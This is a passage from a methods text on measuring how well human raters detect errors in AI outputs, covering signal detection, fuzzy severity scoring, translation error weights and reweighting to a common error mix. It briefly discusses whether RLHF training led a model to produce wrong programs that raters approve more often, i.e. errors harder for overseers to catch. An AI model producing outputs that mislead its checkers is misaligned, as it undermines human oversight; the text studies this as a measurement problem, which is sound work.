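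Other errors have several possible locations. If one sentence of an answer says that digging on a canal began in 1859 and another says 1849, a rater who notices the contradiction may mark either sentence. In a program, two functions may each work alone but expect dates in different formats, and a programmer could fix either one. The analyst should list each of these as one error with two acceptable locations, preferably before seeing any marks.

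The same rule works for a mistake repeated in an answer, such as a false date that appears in five sentences. If a rater marks several of those sentences, the analyst can keep only the highest rating. Developers of lesion-detection software do much the same when their programs mark one area several times.

### The cost of marking

Marking errors takes much longer than approving or rejecting an answer. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), crowd workers marked each error in a text, chose its type and severity, and explained it. They first had to complete a $40 training and qualification task. The researchers paid $3.50 per text and aimed for at least $15 an hour, which allows up to 14 minutes per text. By comparison, Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes to judge an answer about a passage.

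Marking can partly make up for this drawback by showing differences more clearly. In a dataset that Chakraborty analysed, the difference between the best and worst of five imaging methods was 0.055 on the weighted AFROC (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.080) and 0.042 on the response-level AUC (0.007 to 0.077). A study that collects marks may therefore need fewer outputs, though one dataset cannot show how many fewer, and the reduction may be smaller for text.

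In a method from radiology that takes less work, raters give the whole output one rating and mark its most suspicious place, even if they think the output is sound. This can't measure how many errors a rater finds in a long answer, but it is enough to check whether rejections are based on a real error. It also avoids the problem of raters who stop marking once they find one good reason to reject.

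## Weighting errors by severity

A threshold puts an answer with one minor error in the same category as either a perfect answer or one with a dangerous error. Severity weights avoid this by counting every error but giving more severe errors more weight. The analyst has to choose the weights. Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long done this, and later studies often borrow their weights.

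### Where the usual weights come from

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked up to five errors in each segment (one or more sentences) of translated news articles and rated the severity of each error. The articles were translated from English to German and from Chinese to English. Each text had ten translations, some by people and most by machines.

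| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Segment too garbled to separate its errors | 25 |

A segment with one major error, two minor ones and an oddly placed quotation mark scores 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1. A segment that fails completely scores 25, which is also the worst score possible from the other categories, reached with five major errors.

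To choose the weight for major errors, the researchers kept minor errors at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10. For each value, they resampled the data and checked how stable the ranking of the ten versions was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing the versions. The recommended weight in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the general framework they had adapted, was 10.

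This is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking translation systems, but it does not show that a major error is five times as bad for the reader as a minor one. It is also unrelated to how well raters notice errors. An analyst who uses the weight of 5 in a study of medical answers needs a separate reason for it.

There is even less agreement about the worst errors. The general framework recommends a weight of 100 for a "critical" error, ten times the weight of a major one. *MQM-APE* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which uses language models to find translation errors, gives a critical error five times the weight of a major one, and another 2024 study gives it twice the weight. Freitag and colleagues dropped the category because whether an error is critical often depends on what the text is for.

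### How much the weights matter

The exact weights may matter little for ranking translation systems. In the English–German data, ranking the ten versions by major errors alone gives the same order as the full score, except for one swap between neighbours. Systems that make more major errors usually make more minor ones too.

One human translation in the Chinese–English data was an exception, with the second-best score for major errors but the worst of the ten for minor errors. It still came second overall because major errors dominate the total, and it would have stayed second even if minor errors had counted as much as major ones.

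In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), Qian, Orăsan and colleagues tested the weights more directly on translations of emotional posts from Chinese social media. They compared four sets of weights for minor, major and critical errors by repeatedly drawing two random samples of 5,000 translations and correlating the rankings. Weights of 1-5-10 gave an average correlation of 0.27, while 1-3-9, 1-5-15 and 1-5-25 each gave about 0.05.

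This is weak evidence for the first set. Even the best correlation is low, and the researchers don't explain how they matched translations across two samples that would have contained different ones. It is also hard to see why raising the weight of a critical error from 10 to 15 would make a ranking so much less stable, since most translations would keep roughly the same place.

Lu and colleagues try to remove unimportant errors before weighting the rest. A language model lists the errors in a translation, corrects each one separately and then checks whether the correction improved the translation. If it didn't, the error no longer counts. This made the scores agree slightly better with human scores for most of the eight models tested. An analyst could use the same check on errors in factual answers, although a model that wrongly reports an error may also wrongly rate its own correction as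 an improvement.

### Whether annotators agree on severity

A severity-weighted score can only be as accurate as the severity labels it uses. In Freitag and colleagues' study, six translators per language pair each rated about the same amount of output from the same systems, so their average scores should have been similar. The averages ranged from 15% below the overall mean to 23% above it for English–German, and from 29% below to 26% above for Chinese–English.

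Averages can also hide disagreement about individual errors. Kocmi and colleagues compared the errors that two groups of trained annotators marked in the same German translations. About 50% of the errors overlapped with one marked by the other group, but only 24% overlapped and had the same severity. So when the groups marked the same place, they agreed on its severity a little under half the time. Chance alone would produce 56% agreement, because both groups called about two-thirds of their errors minor.

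The comparison is rough, because one group marked more than six times as many errors as the other, and overlapping marks may often have referred to different problems. But when annotators repeated their own work two months later, the severity matched in only about 58% of the overlapping marks.

Both groups labelled about a third of their errors major, so the share of major errors may be fairly reliable in a large sample even if the label on any particular error is not. A reliable share is enough for comparing translation systems, but it is less useful in a study of raters, which compares each verdict with the label of a particular output.

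Kocmi and colleagues point out that the sum of the weights grows with the length of the text. A passage with two major errors scores 10, and the same passage printed twice scores 20, although its quality has not changed. Annotators may also mark one mistake in two places, which counts it twice, as when a wrong German verb requires the wrong auxiliary verb too. Dividing the sum by the length solves the first problem but makes a dangerous error count for less in a longer answer.

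### Degrees of error in signal detection

The formulas for d′ and c require hit and false-alarm rates, so a total of weighted errors is not enough. Parasuraman and colleagues' fuzzy signal detection theory calculates these rates from graded labels, so an output can count as partly flawed and partly sound.

Each output gets a number s between 0 and 1 for how flawed it is, and the rater's response gets a number r between 0 and 1 for how strongly the rater rejects it. For each output,

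hit = min(s, r)

false alarm = max(r − s, 0)

miss = max(s − r, 0)

correct approval = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

The four numbers always add up to 1. If an output is flawed to degree 0.8 and the rater rejects it to degree 0.9, the result is 0.8 of a hit, 0.1 of a false alarm and 0.1 of a correct approval. The rater rejected it slightly too strongly, so there is no miss. The rates for a whole set of outputs are

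H = sum of hits / sum of s

F = sum of false alarms / sum of (1 − s)

and d′ and c follow from H and F in the usual way. If every s and r is 0 or 1, the method gives the same results as ordinary signal detection.

The analyst needs a rule for choosing s. In the researchers' air traffic example, s depends on the distance between two aircraft: s is 1 for a collision, 0.9 at the legal minimum of 5 nautical miles, 0.5 at 10 miles and almost 0 at 20. They acknowledge that such rules can look somewhat arbitrary, but note that a sharp cut-off can be arbitrary too.

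They also give a good reason to use degrees. Suppose a car's collision alarm sounds when another vehicle is very close but not quite close enough to meet the definition of danger. Ordinary signal detection counts this as a false alarm, just like an alarm on an empty road, while the fuzzy method counts it as mostly a hit.

### The 200 outputs again

Suppose an analyst sets s at 0 for the medical answers without errors, 0.2 for those with one minor error, 0.7 for those with one major error and 1 for those mostly wrong. The rater only approves or rejects, so r is 0 or 1. Rejecting an answer adds s to the hits and 1 − s to the false alarms.

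| Errors in the output | Outputs | s | Rejected | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| One minor error | 60 | 0.2 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| One major error | 40 | 0.7 | 24 | 16.8 | 7.2 |
| Six wrong claims | 20 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 65 | 37.8 | 27.2 |

The values of s add up to 12 + 28 + 20 = 60, which leaves 140 for the sum of 1 − s.

H = 37.8/60 = 0.630, F = 27.2/140 = 0.194

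d′ = 0.33 + 0.86 = 1.19

c = −½(0.33 − 0.86) = 0.27

With yes-or-no verdicts, s can be the share of users who would want an answer rejected. Suppose that 20% of users would want an answer rejected for any error, 50% only for a major error or worse, and 30% only if it is mostly wrong. Then s is 0.2 for an answer with a minor error, 0.7 for one with a major error, and 1 for one that is mostly wrong, as in the table. An analyst could therefore set s by asking users which answers they would want rejected, instead of inventing a number.

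The next table shows how other choices of s change the results. The third row uses the translation weights divided by 25, on the assumption that each of the worst answers has two major and four minor errors.

| s for minor error, major error, mostly wrong | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 1 | 0.630 | 0.194 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 1 | 0.548 | 0.157 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.04, 0.2, 0.56 (translation weights) | 0.717 | 0.278 | 1.16 | 0.01 |
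| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 (share of claims wrong) | 0.668 | 0.283 | 1.01 | 0.07 |

Sensitivity hardly changes across the first three rows, but c ranges from almost neutral to clearly lenient. Weighting has not removed the threshold problem, because c still depends on how the analyst divides the outputs between the piles.

Weighting reduces the effect of wrong severity labels. Suppose that, in answers with a single error, a labeller calls one-fifth of the minor errors major and one-fifth of the major errors minor. Under the major-error rule, d′ falls from 1.50 to about 1.23. With s at 0.2 and 0.7, it falls only from 1.19 to 1.07, because each mislabelled error puts half of an answer in the wrong category instead of the whole answer.

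### When the verdict is only yes or no

A yes-or-no verdict cannot match a label of 0.7, because rejecting the answer adds 0.3 of a false alarm and approving it adds 0.7 of a miss. Even a rater who rejects exactly the 60 answers with major errors gets imperfect rates.

H = (28 + 20)/60 = 0.800, F = 12/140 = 0.086

d′ = 0.84 + 1.37 = 2.21

Under the major-error rule, the same rater had a d′ of 5.09 after the log-linear correction, which was as high as this set allows.

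The fuzzy d′ also does not reliably favour raters who follow the middle course. The table compares three raters who each follow a different rule without mistakes. Two of them have a rate of exactly 0 or 1, so all three rows use the correction.

| Rater rejects | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer with an error | 0.992 | 0.429 | 2.58 | −1.11 |
| Every answer with a major error | 0.795 | 0.089 | 2.17 | 0.26 |
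| Only the mostly wrong answers | 0.336 | 0.004 | 2.27 | 1.56 |

The last rater approves all 40 answers with a single major error, such as a wrong dose, and still gets a higher d′ than the rater who rejects them. This happens because z becomes extreme near 0 and 1, so a rater who avoids every partial false alarm gains more d′ than they lose through a poor hit rate.

Parasuraman and colleagues warn that forcing yes-or-no verdicts on graded cases can understate accuracy, most of all when s is close to 0.5. A rater who receives many outputs with s near 0.5 will therefore look worse than an equally good rater who receives clearer ones. Giving all raters the same outputs, or the same mix of severities, avoids this.

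If responses must be yes or no, the researchers suggest rounding s to 0 or 1 at a cut-off that suits the task. The analyst can also repeat the calculation with several cut-offs. Rounding is equivalent to using response-level thresholds, which are scales on which s is always 0 or 1.

### What happens when s is the share of wrong claims

Setting s to the share of an output's claims that are wrong gives the same result as copying each verdict to every claim in the output, if the rater gives only yes-or-no verdicts and all outputs have the same number of claims. This method looks more objective because nobody has to invent a number.

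If an output has n claims and k of them are wrong, s is k/n. The fuzzy hit rate is then

H = sum of k/n over rejected outputs / sum of k/n over all outputs

Since n is the same everywhere, it cancels out. The hit rate becomes the share of wrong claims that are in rejected outputs, and the false-alarm rate becomes the same share for sound claims. For the medical answers, this gives the same d′ of 1.01 and c of 0.07 as copying the verdicts did. If the outputs differ in length, weighting each output by its number of claims gives the same match.

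The objection to copying verdicts therefore applies here too. The d′ comes only from the rater rejecting outputs with a high s more often than outputs with a low s, so it does not measure whether the rater found any of the errors.

### An experiment with seven durations

If yes-or-no verdicts are the problem, raters could give graded responses instead. Szalma and Hancock (2013), in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, tested this with a simple perceptual task. Six observers watched a light grey square appear on a screen for one of seven durations and rated each duration from 1 (shortest) to 7 (longest). The durations ran from 200 to 680 milliseconds in steps of 80 in the easier condition, and from 200 to 320 milliseconds in steps of 20 in the harder one.

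For the fuzzy analysis, the researchers spread both the durations and the ratings evenly from 0 to 1. For the ordinary analysis, they had to sort both into two groups, "short" and "long", with long durations as the signal. The middle of the seven categories did not naturally belong to either group, so they did the calculation twice, counting it once as short and once as long.

They also used points to shift the observers' cut-offs. In what they call the lenient condition, observers lost ten points for underestimating a duration and one point for overestimating it. The conservative condition reversed these penalties, and the neutral condition made them equal. "Lenient" here means ready to report a signal, which in a study of flawed outputs would mean ready to reject an output.

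The table shows the results for participant 1 in the 80-millisecond condition. Log β is another measure of bias. It equals d′ × c when the two curves have the same width, so it has the same sign as c.

| Scoring | d′ | Log β, lenient | Log β, neutral | Log β, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle counts as short | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Middle counts as long | 0.97 | −0.36 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
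| Fuzzy | 1.54 | −0.17 | 1.02 | 0.76 |

Moving the middle category raised d′ by about a fifth and reversed the apparent bias in the lenient condition, although the observer had pressed the same keys.

The criterion c fell because the recoding also turned a rating of 4 from a "short" response into a "long" one, which raises both H and F. Counting more cases as signals usually raises c, as the any-error rule did for the 200 medical answers.

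The second experiment separates the two effects because observers in one condition could answer only yes or no, so recoding the middle duration changed the labels but not the responses. For participant 1, log β rose from −1.11 to −0.63 in the neutral condition and also rose in the other two. The second observer with usable results showed the same pattern.

### Why a higher d′ does not make a better method

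In the first experiment, the fuzzy d′ was higher than the ordinary d′ in every comparison that Szalma and Hancock could make. They suggest that sorting graded responses into two groups discards information and so underestimates what observers can do. This is plausible, but the higher values do not show it, because nobody knows an observer's true sensitivity and the two methods measure it on different scales.

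The fuzzy method gives partial credit for near misses, and some of that credit requires no ability. Suppose someone presses 4 every time without looking at the screen. Since the seven durations are equally common, the average s is 0.5. The average hit, min(s, 0.5), is 0.357, and the average false alarm is 0.143.

H = 0.357/0.5 = 0.714, F = 0.143/0.5 = 0.286

d′ = 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.13

Someone who pressed the seven keys at random would get a fuzzy d′ of about 0.61. In the harder condition, the six observers' values ranged from 1.11 to 1.30, close to the score for pressing 4 every time. The ordinary analysis showed that the observers could tell the durations apart to some extent, but a fuzzy d′ of 1.13 is not evidence that they could.

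The same thing would happen with text. A rater who gave all 200 medical answers a severity of 0.5 without reading them would have an H of 0.70, an F of 0.41 and a d′ of 0.74. To estimate the d′ a rater would get without detecting any errors, an analyst can shuffle the rater's responses among the outputs many times and calculate d′ each time. The rater's actual d′ is evidence of an ability to detect errors only if it clearly exceeds the shuffled values.

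When observers in the second experiment answered only yes or no, the fuzzy d′ was lower than the ordinary d′. For participant 1, the ordinary d′ was 1.69 or 1.68, depending on the middle category, and the fuzzy d′ was 1.16. If a higher d′ meant a better method, the fuzzy method would be better for ratings but worse for yes-or-no answers.

A better argument for the fuzzy method is that its results fitted the assumptions behind d′ more often. In the harder condition of the first experiment, the data from five of the six observers were consistent with two normal curves of equal width. This supports using the usual formulas with fuzzy rates, but a d′ of 0 still doesn't have its usual meaning. In the easier condition, the data from only two of the six were consistent with equal widths. Szalma and Hancock say that the fuzzy method is not necessarily superior.

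Correlating s with r gives no credit to a rater who always gives the same response. But the correlation can be high even when responses differ greatly from s. In an example from Parasuraman and colleagues, a rater's responses run only from 0.3 to 0.7 while s runs from 0 to 1. The correlation is above 0.99, although the rater greatly overstates the smallest errors and understates the largest. The fuzzy d′ for these data is 1.85, whereas a perfect match would be at the ceiling. Correlation is the better choice for testing whether raters put outputs in the right order, but it cannot show whether they reject too much or too little.

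### Three meanings of severity

A severity weight may represent how wrong an output is, how visible its error is, or how much harm approving the output would cause, and these often differ.

| Problem in a medical answer | How wrong? | How visible? | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg | One claim in ten | Easy to miss | High |
| Six drugs with the wrong year of approval | Most claims | Hard to see without checking | Low |
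| A paragraph of scrambled words | Much of the text | Obvious | Low, because nobody could act on it |

Standard definitions of severity can mix how much an error changes the meaning with how noticeable it is. Freitag and colleagues had annotators mark an error as major if it could confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changed the meaning significantly or because it appeared "in a visible or important part of the content". A small slip in a headline could therefore count as major because people would notice it.

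Giving more weight to more visible errors is reasonable for judging translations, since a visible mistake annoys more readers. In a study of error detection, it gives raters extra credit for catching easy errors. Suppose 50 answers have a hidden error and 50 have an obvious one, all equally harmful, and a rater rejects 30% of the first group and 90% of the second. The plain hit rate is 0.60. If obvious errors have a weight of 5 and hidden ones a weight of 1, the weighted hit rate is (0.30 + 5 × 0.90)/6, or 0.80. With a false-alarm rate of 0.10, d′ rises from 1.53 to 2.12, although the rater is no better at finding errors.

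It is clearer to leave visibility out of the weights and report hit rates separately for hidden and obvious errors. The people who assign severity should not know how many raters caught each error, or they may downgrade the ones everybody missed.

The severity of an error depends on how the output is used as well as on what it says. A wrong dose matters more in advice to a patient than in a short story. The same labelled answers could therefore need different severity weights in different settings, even though the number and type of errors would stay the same.

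### Using costs to find the best cut-off

Signal detection theory already has a place for costs, and it is the cut-off. A rater should reject an output if, given how suspicious it looks, approving it has the higher expected cost. That is the case when

P(flawed) × cost of a miss > P(sound) × cost of a false alarm

If both curves are normal and equally wide, and correct verdicts cost nothing, the best criterion is

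c = ln[(sound outputs × cost of a false alarm) / (flawed outputs × cost of a miss)] / d′

When misses and false alarms have equal weight, this is the formula used earlier for individual claims. Giving misses more weight lowers the best c, so the rater should reject more readily. The effect is smaller when d′ is high, because a rater who can easily tell correct work from flawed work has less need to favor either response.

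Under the major-error rule, the set of 200 has 60 flawed outputs and 140 sound ones, and the original rater has a d′ of 1.50 and a c of 0.23. If approving a flawed output is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best c is ln(140/60)/1.50, or 0.56, so this rater rejects slightly too readily. If it is ten times as bad, the best c is ln(140/600)/1.50, or −0.97, and the same rater is far too lenient.

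The rater's 18 misses and 23 false alarms would then give a weighted total of 18 × 10 + 23 = 203. At the best cut-off, H would be about 0.96 and F about 0.59, giving between two and three misses, about 82 false alarms and a weighted total of about 108. Rejecting everything would give a total of 140. The rater's actual cut-off would be the best one if a miss were weighted about 1.7 times as heavily as a false alarm.

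If approving some flawed outputs does more harm than approving others, the analyst can use the average harm in the formula. This works only if the more harmful errors are as easy to see as the less harmful ones. Otherwise, the best verdict at a given level of suspicion would depend on the kind of error.

Raters can adjust to error penalties only if they know them, and even then they may not shift their cut-offs as intended. In the duration experiment, participant 1 was much readier to report long durations in the lenient condition than in the neutral one. But in the conservative condition, which should have made them least ready, their log β was slightly lower than in the neutral one, indicating slightly more readiness.

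If an analyst raises s for dangerous errors and also uses a high penalty for misses to find the best cut-off, the danger counts twice. Keeping penalties out of s avoids this and lets the analyst change them without new labels.

### Confidence is not severity

Researchers often ask raters how confident they are that an output is wrong. That confidence is unsuitable as r because s is how wrong the output is, and a rater can be certain about a trivial error or unsure about a serious one.

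Suppose a medical answer gives the wrong year for a drug's approval, with an s of 0.2. A rater who knows the right year is 100% sure that the answer contains an error, so r is 1. The formula produces 0.2 of a hit and 0.8 of a false alarm, so it scores a correct judgement as mostly wrong. Another rater, who knows less and has only a vague feeling about the answer, reports 20% confidence, which matches s perfectly.

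Parasuraman and colleagues allow r to come from confidence but prefer r and s to measure the same thing. In air traffic control, for example, s could come from the actual distance between two aircraft and r from the controller's estimate of that distance. They warn against comparing results across systems if the two scales may not match, though comparisons within one system can still be useful.

The mismatch would be severe in Wen and colleagues' programming task, in which raters gave their confidence that a program was correct. If an analyst set s to the share of tests a program failed, a program that failed one of 34 tests would have an s of 0.03, and a rater who was certain it was wrong would be given 0.97 of a false alarm. That rater would be right under the study's own rule, which requires a correct program to pass every test.

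Confidence ratings work well with yes-or-no labels. For graded labels, it is better to ask raters "How serious are the errors in this answer?" and give them the same definitions and examples that the labellers use. It also makes sense to ask separately how confident they are, so that a rater who suspects a serious error but isn't sure of it can record that doubt.

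## Choosing a rule and comparing two models

Researchers who compare raters' verdicts on two models, or on one model before and after more training, should score both sets of outputs under the same rule. Even then, the choice of rule can determine which model's errors seem harder to detect.

Suppose the 200 medical answers came from model 1, and the same rater then judges 200 answers from model 2, which makes more minor errors and fewer major ones.

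| Errors in the output | Model 1 outputs (rejected) | Model 2 outputs (rejected) | Rejection rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 (8) | 80 (8) | 10% |
| One minor error | 60 (15) | 100 (25) | 25% |
| One major error | 40 (24) | 10 (6) | 60% |
| Mostly wrong | 20 (18) | 10 (9) | 90% |

The rater rejects each kind of output at the same rate for both models, so the rater is equally good at checking both, but the scores differ. The last row of the next table uses the graded weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 1 from the section on severity.

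| Scoring rule | Misses, model 1 | Misses, model 2 | d′, model 1 | d′, model 2 | c, model 1 | c, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 52.5% | 66.7% | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Major errors only | 30.0% | 25.0% | 1.50 | 1.58 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Mostly wrong | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.92 | 2.10 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Graded weights | 37.0% | 50.8% | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Only the mix of errors changed between the two models, but either rule can lead to a wrong conclusion. Someone who used the any-error rule might conclude that model 2 had learned to hide its mistakes, while the same verdicts scored under the major-error rule suggest that its mistakes are slightly easier to spot.

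The hit rate depends on which outputs count as flawed. Under the any-error rule, outputs with one minor error make up half of the flawed outputs for model 1 and five-sixths for model 2. The rater rejects only a quarter of them, so the hit rate is lower for model 2. Under the major-error rule, these outputs count as sound. Mostly wrong outputs, which are easy to catch, then make up a third of the flawed outputs for model 1 and half for model 2, so the hit rate is higher for model 2, at 75% compared with 70%. The false-alarm rate is also higher, at 18.3% compared with 16.4%, but not by enough to cancel the gain.

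A small change to the major-error rule reverses model 2's small advantage. If a minor error has a weight of 0.02 and anything worse has a weight of 1, d′ is 1.48 for model 1 and 1.44 for model 2.

### A real comparison that depends on the labels

The best setting for an AI code reviewer can also depend on the labels. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. All the patches passed the benchmark's own tests, but 60 failed a stronger set. After collecting the verdicts, the researchers checked every label against seven written rules. They relabelled eight "wrong" patches as correct, mostly because the failed test checked a detail the task had not asked for, and three "correct" ones as wrong.

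Claude Sonnet 5.5 had its best balanced accuracy at low effort under the original labels and at high effort under the corrected ones. Claude Opus 5.5's best setting moved from medium to high, although those two settings differed by a tiny amount under both sets of labels.

The main finding held under both sets of labels. Opus approved fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort (45% against 67% under the corrected labels). But for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong after the correction, the task may not have required what the failed test checked. Without those 32, the difference was still 22 percentage points, but its 95% interval ran from a reduction of 44 points to an increase of 1. The interval is wide partly because only 23 wrong patches remained. Opus chose the 32 patches after the researchers knew the overall results, so a person should repeat that step before anyone relies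 on it.

### When the mix is part of the answer

Whether to adjust for differences in the mix of errors depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that wants to know which model is safer to use with this rater should keep each model's own mix. The rater approves 135 of model 1's answers, and 18 of those (13%) contain a major error. The rater approves 152 of model 2's answers, and 5 of those (3%) contain one. Model 2 is therefore the safer choice if minor errors do little harm, even though the rater is no better at checking it.

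The difference in mix makes it harder to tell whether model 2 makes its errors more convincing. Usher-Smith and colleagues show how large this effect can be with a hypothetical medical example. In a study that compares hospital patients with people who have no symptoms of the disease, a test for bacterial infection catches 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of people without one. In the general population, the same test catches 72% and clears 92%, so d′ falls from 3.76 to 1.99.

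Changing how many outputs are flawed, without changing the kinds of error they contain, would change how often a "yes" is right but not d′ or c, which depend only on H and F. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) recalculates results this way for models that read brain scans, holding H and F fixed while varying the share of positive images from 10% to 90%. In the two-model example, 60% of the outputs in each set contain an error, so the fall in d′ under the any-error rule comes entirely from the difference in the kinds of error.

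*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that, in face recognition, how well people caught false matches similarly depended on which algorithm had produced them and on its security setting. A stricter setting presumably lets through only the false matches in which the two faces look most alike, and these would be harder for people to catch.

The same distinction matters for Wen and colleagues' comparison of models before and after RLHF. It covers only questions that both versions got wrong, but the two versions' errors may not be equally easy to find, since a program that crashes immediately and one that fails only on large inputs both count as wrong. Raters approved more wrong programs after RLHF, and part of that rise could reflect a shift towards errors that are hard to find in any program.

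That shift would still be a real effect of the training, so a developer should include it when asking whether RLHF made the model's wrong programs harder to check. To find out whether RLHF made the same kind of error look more convincing, the developer should remove the shift by giving both versions the same mix of errors.

### Reweighting to a common mix

To compare the two models on the same mix of errors, the analyst first chooses a common mix. One option is to pool the two sets, which gives 40% without errors, 40% with one minor error, 12.5% with one major error and 7.5% mostly wrong. Each output then gets the weight

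weight = share of its kind in the common mix / share of its kind in that model's outputs

| Errors in the output | Common mix, per 200 | Weight, model 1 | Weight, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| One minor error | 80 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| One major error | 25 | 0.625 | 2.50 |
| Mostly wrong | 15 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

H is the total weight of the rejected flawed outputs divided by the total weight of all flawed outputs, and F is the same ratio for sound outputs. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) derives this formula to estimate how a model would perform on a different patient population.

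Under the any-error rule, both models now have the same rates.

H = (80 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.90)/120 = 48.5/120 = 0.404

F = 8/80 = 0.100

d′ = −0.24 + 1.28 = 1.04

The scores for the two models also match under the other rules, with a d′ of 1.50 under the major-error rule and 1.08 with the graded weights. The apparent differences between them have disappeared, as they should.

Reweighting can also reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the raw scores. If the rater had rejected only five of model 2's ten outputs with one major error, instead of six, the raw miss rate under the major-error rule would be 30% for both models. But among outputs with one major error, the rater would miss 50% of model 2's and 40% of model 1's. With the common mix, the miss rates would be 29% for model 1 and 35% for model 2, and d′ would be 1.50 and 1.32.

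In this case the difference comes from one verdict. Model 2 has only ten such outputs, and the weights make them count as 25, so the effect of any chance variation in those ten verdicts is also multiplied by 2.5. The 95% interval for a rejection rate of five in ten runs from about 24% to 76%. Weights as large as 2.5 suggest that the test needs more outputs of that kind.

If one model has no outputs of some kind, weighting cannot make up for the missing verdicts. *A novel approach for identifying and addressing case-mix heterogeneity* (2019), which proposes standardising medical trials to one population before combining them, notes that a broad population makes the result more widely applicable, but that some trials may have no patients like some of the people in it. It also suggests standardising to the population that public health authorities encounter. For raters, that would be the mix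 of outputs they will check in their normal work.

The common mix balances only the kinds of error that the analyst has labelled. If model 2's minor errors are mostly wrong years and model 1's are mostly misspelt drug names, one set could still be harder to detect than the other. More detailed labels help, but they leave fewer outputs of each kind. Planting the same errors in both models' answers avoids this problem, but it tests raters on errors that the models did not make themselves.

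### Choosing a rule before seeing the verdicts

An analyst choosing a rule should start with what happens after a rater approves an output. Approval may add a patch to a product, send an article to print, or become a reward in training. The analyst can then score the unit that the approval acts on, which is the whole output if people use it unchanged, or the individual claim if they keep some parts and discard others. In RLHF, the reward usually goes to the whole response, so a rater who approves a response with one invented quotation helps to reward the quotation too.

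Next, the analyst sets the threshold or weights, using a pilot or how serious different errors are, but not the main verdicts. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) shows how choosing a threshold after seeing the results can confuse a comparison. Of the thresholds tested from 2 to 4, 3 gave the best results for GPT and DeepSeek, but 2.5 was best for Qianwen. Comparing the models under one agreed rule requires a fixed threshold, because giving each model its own best threshold measures what it could achieve after tuning.

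Finally, the raters need instructions that match the rule. Shen and colleagues told their AI reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to treat comments on style, security, performance and complexity as feedback. A reviewer who noticed a security weakness and approved the patch anyway could have followed these instructions, so the labels would have to count the patch as sound unless the weakness also broke a requirement.

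A response-level threshold suits code that a project merges whole, because one serious defect can break a program however good the rest is. A patch should count as flawed if it has any functional defect that matters. If raters are deciding whether to merge the patch, it should also count as flawed if its style is unacceptable.

METR used two thresholds for merging a patch. When a patch passed only if the maintainers accepted it, the models' pass rates were on average 34.9 percentage points lower than with the automatic tests. Counting patches that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being acceptable reduced the gap to 23.8 points. The maintainers were stricter than the tests under both thresholds, but the size of the gap depended on the threshold.

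If an editor can correct part of an answer, for example by deleting a false sentence and keeping the rest, claim-level scoring is the better match. The analyst can then see whether the editor removes errors and whether they also remove correct claims.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied 101 physicians who wrote patient management plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's advice alone. A single verdict on the model's whole answer would not record which recommendations the physicians used. But the final plan does not show whether a physician rejected a recommendation or overlooked it, so raters in a study of error detection should judge each recommendation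 separately.

If a patient may follow advice without checking it, the advice should count as flawed when it contains at least one error that could cause serious harm. If it were scored by its share of correct claims, an answer with nine correct claims and one dangerous dose would score 90%.

The threshold should count omissions as errors. Wu and colleagues tested 20 general models and four medical AI tools on 100 cases and altered versions of them. The share of cases in which the advice could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. A rule that counted only false or harmful recommendations would have classed most of the dangerous answers as sound.

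An error counted as severe in that study only if all three physicians rated it severe. This makes the label more trustworthy but moves disputed errors down to "moderate", so an analyst who uses such labels should check how the results change if two votes are enough. The researchers also combined errors into a score with weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm. They chose these weights to keep the ranking of models stable, so the weights have the same weakness as those from translation research.

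### What to report

Even a well-chosen rule will not suit every reader, and someone else may use the same raters for a different purpose. A report of the results should therefore include:

- the number of outputs and the rejection rate for each kind of error, separately for each model
- H, F, d′ and c under every threshold that a reasonable person might use, with the one chosen in advance clearly marked
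- results under several sets of severity weights, if the study uses weights
- results for each model's own mix and for the common mix
- intervals that allow for the choice of both outputs and raters

The rejection rates are the most useful item, because readers can calculate many of the others from them. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that, under the STARD guidelines for studies of medical tests, researchers should likewise describe how severe the participants' disease was.

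In the two-model example, the size of the gap between the models depends on the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 1, d′ is 1.13 for model 1 and 0.71 for model 2. With the translation weights from the previous section, the values are 1.16 and 1.10. A reader who saw only one of these pairs would misjudge how certain the gap is.

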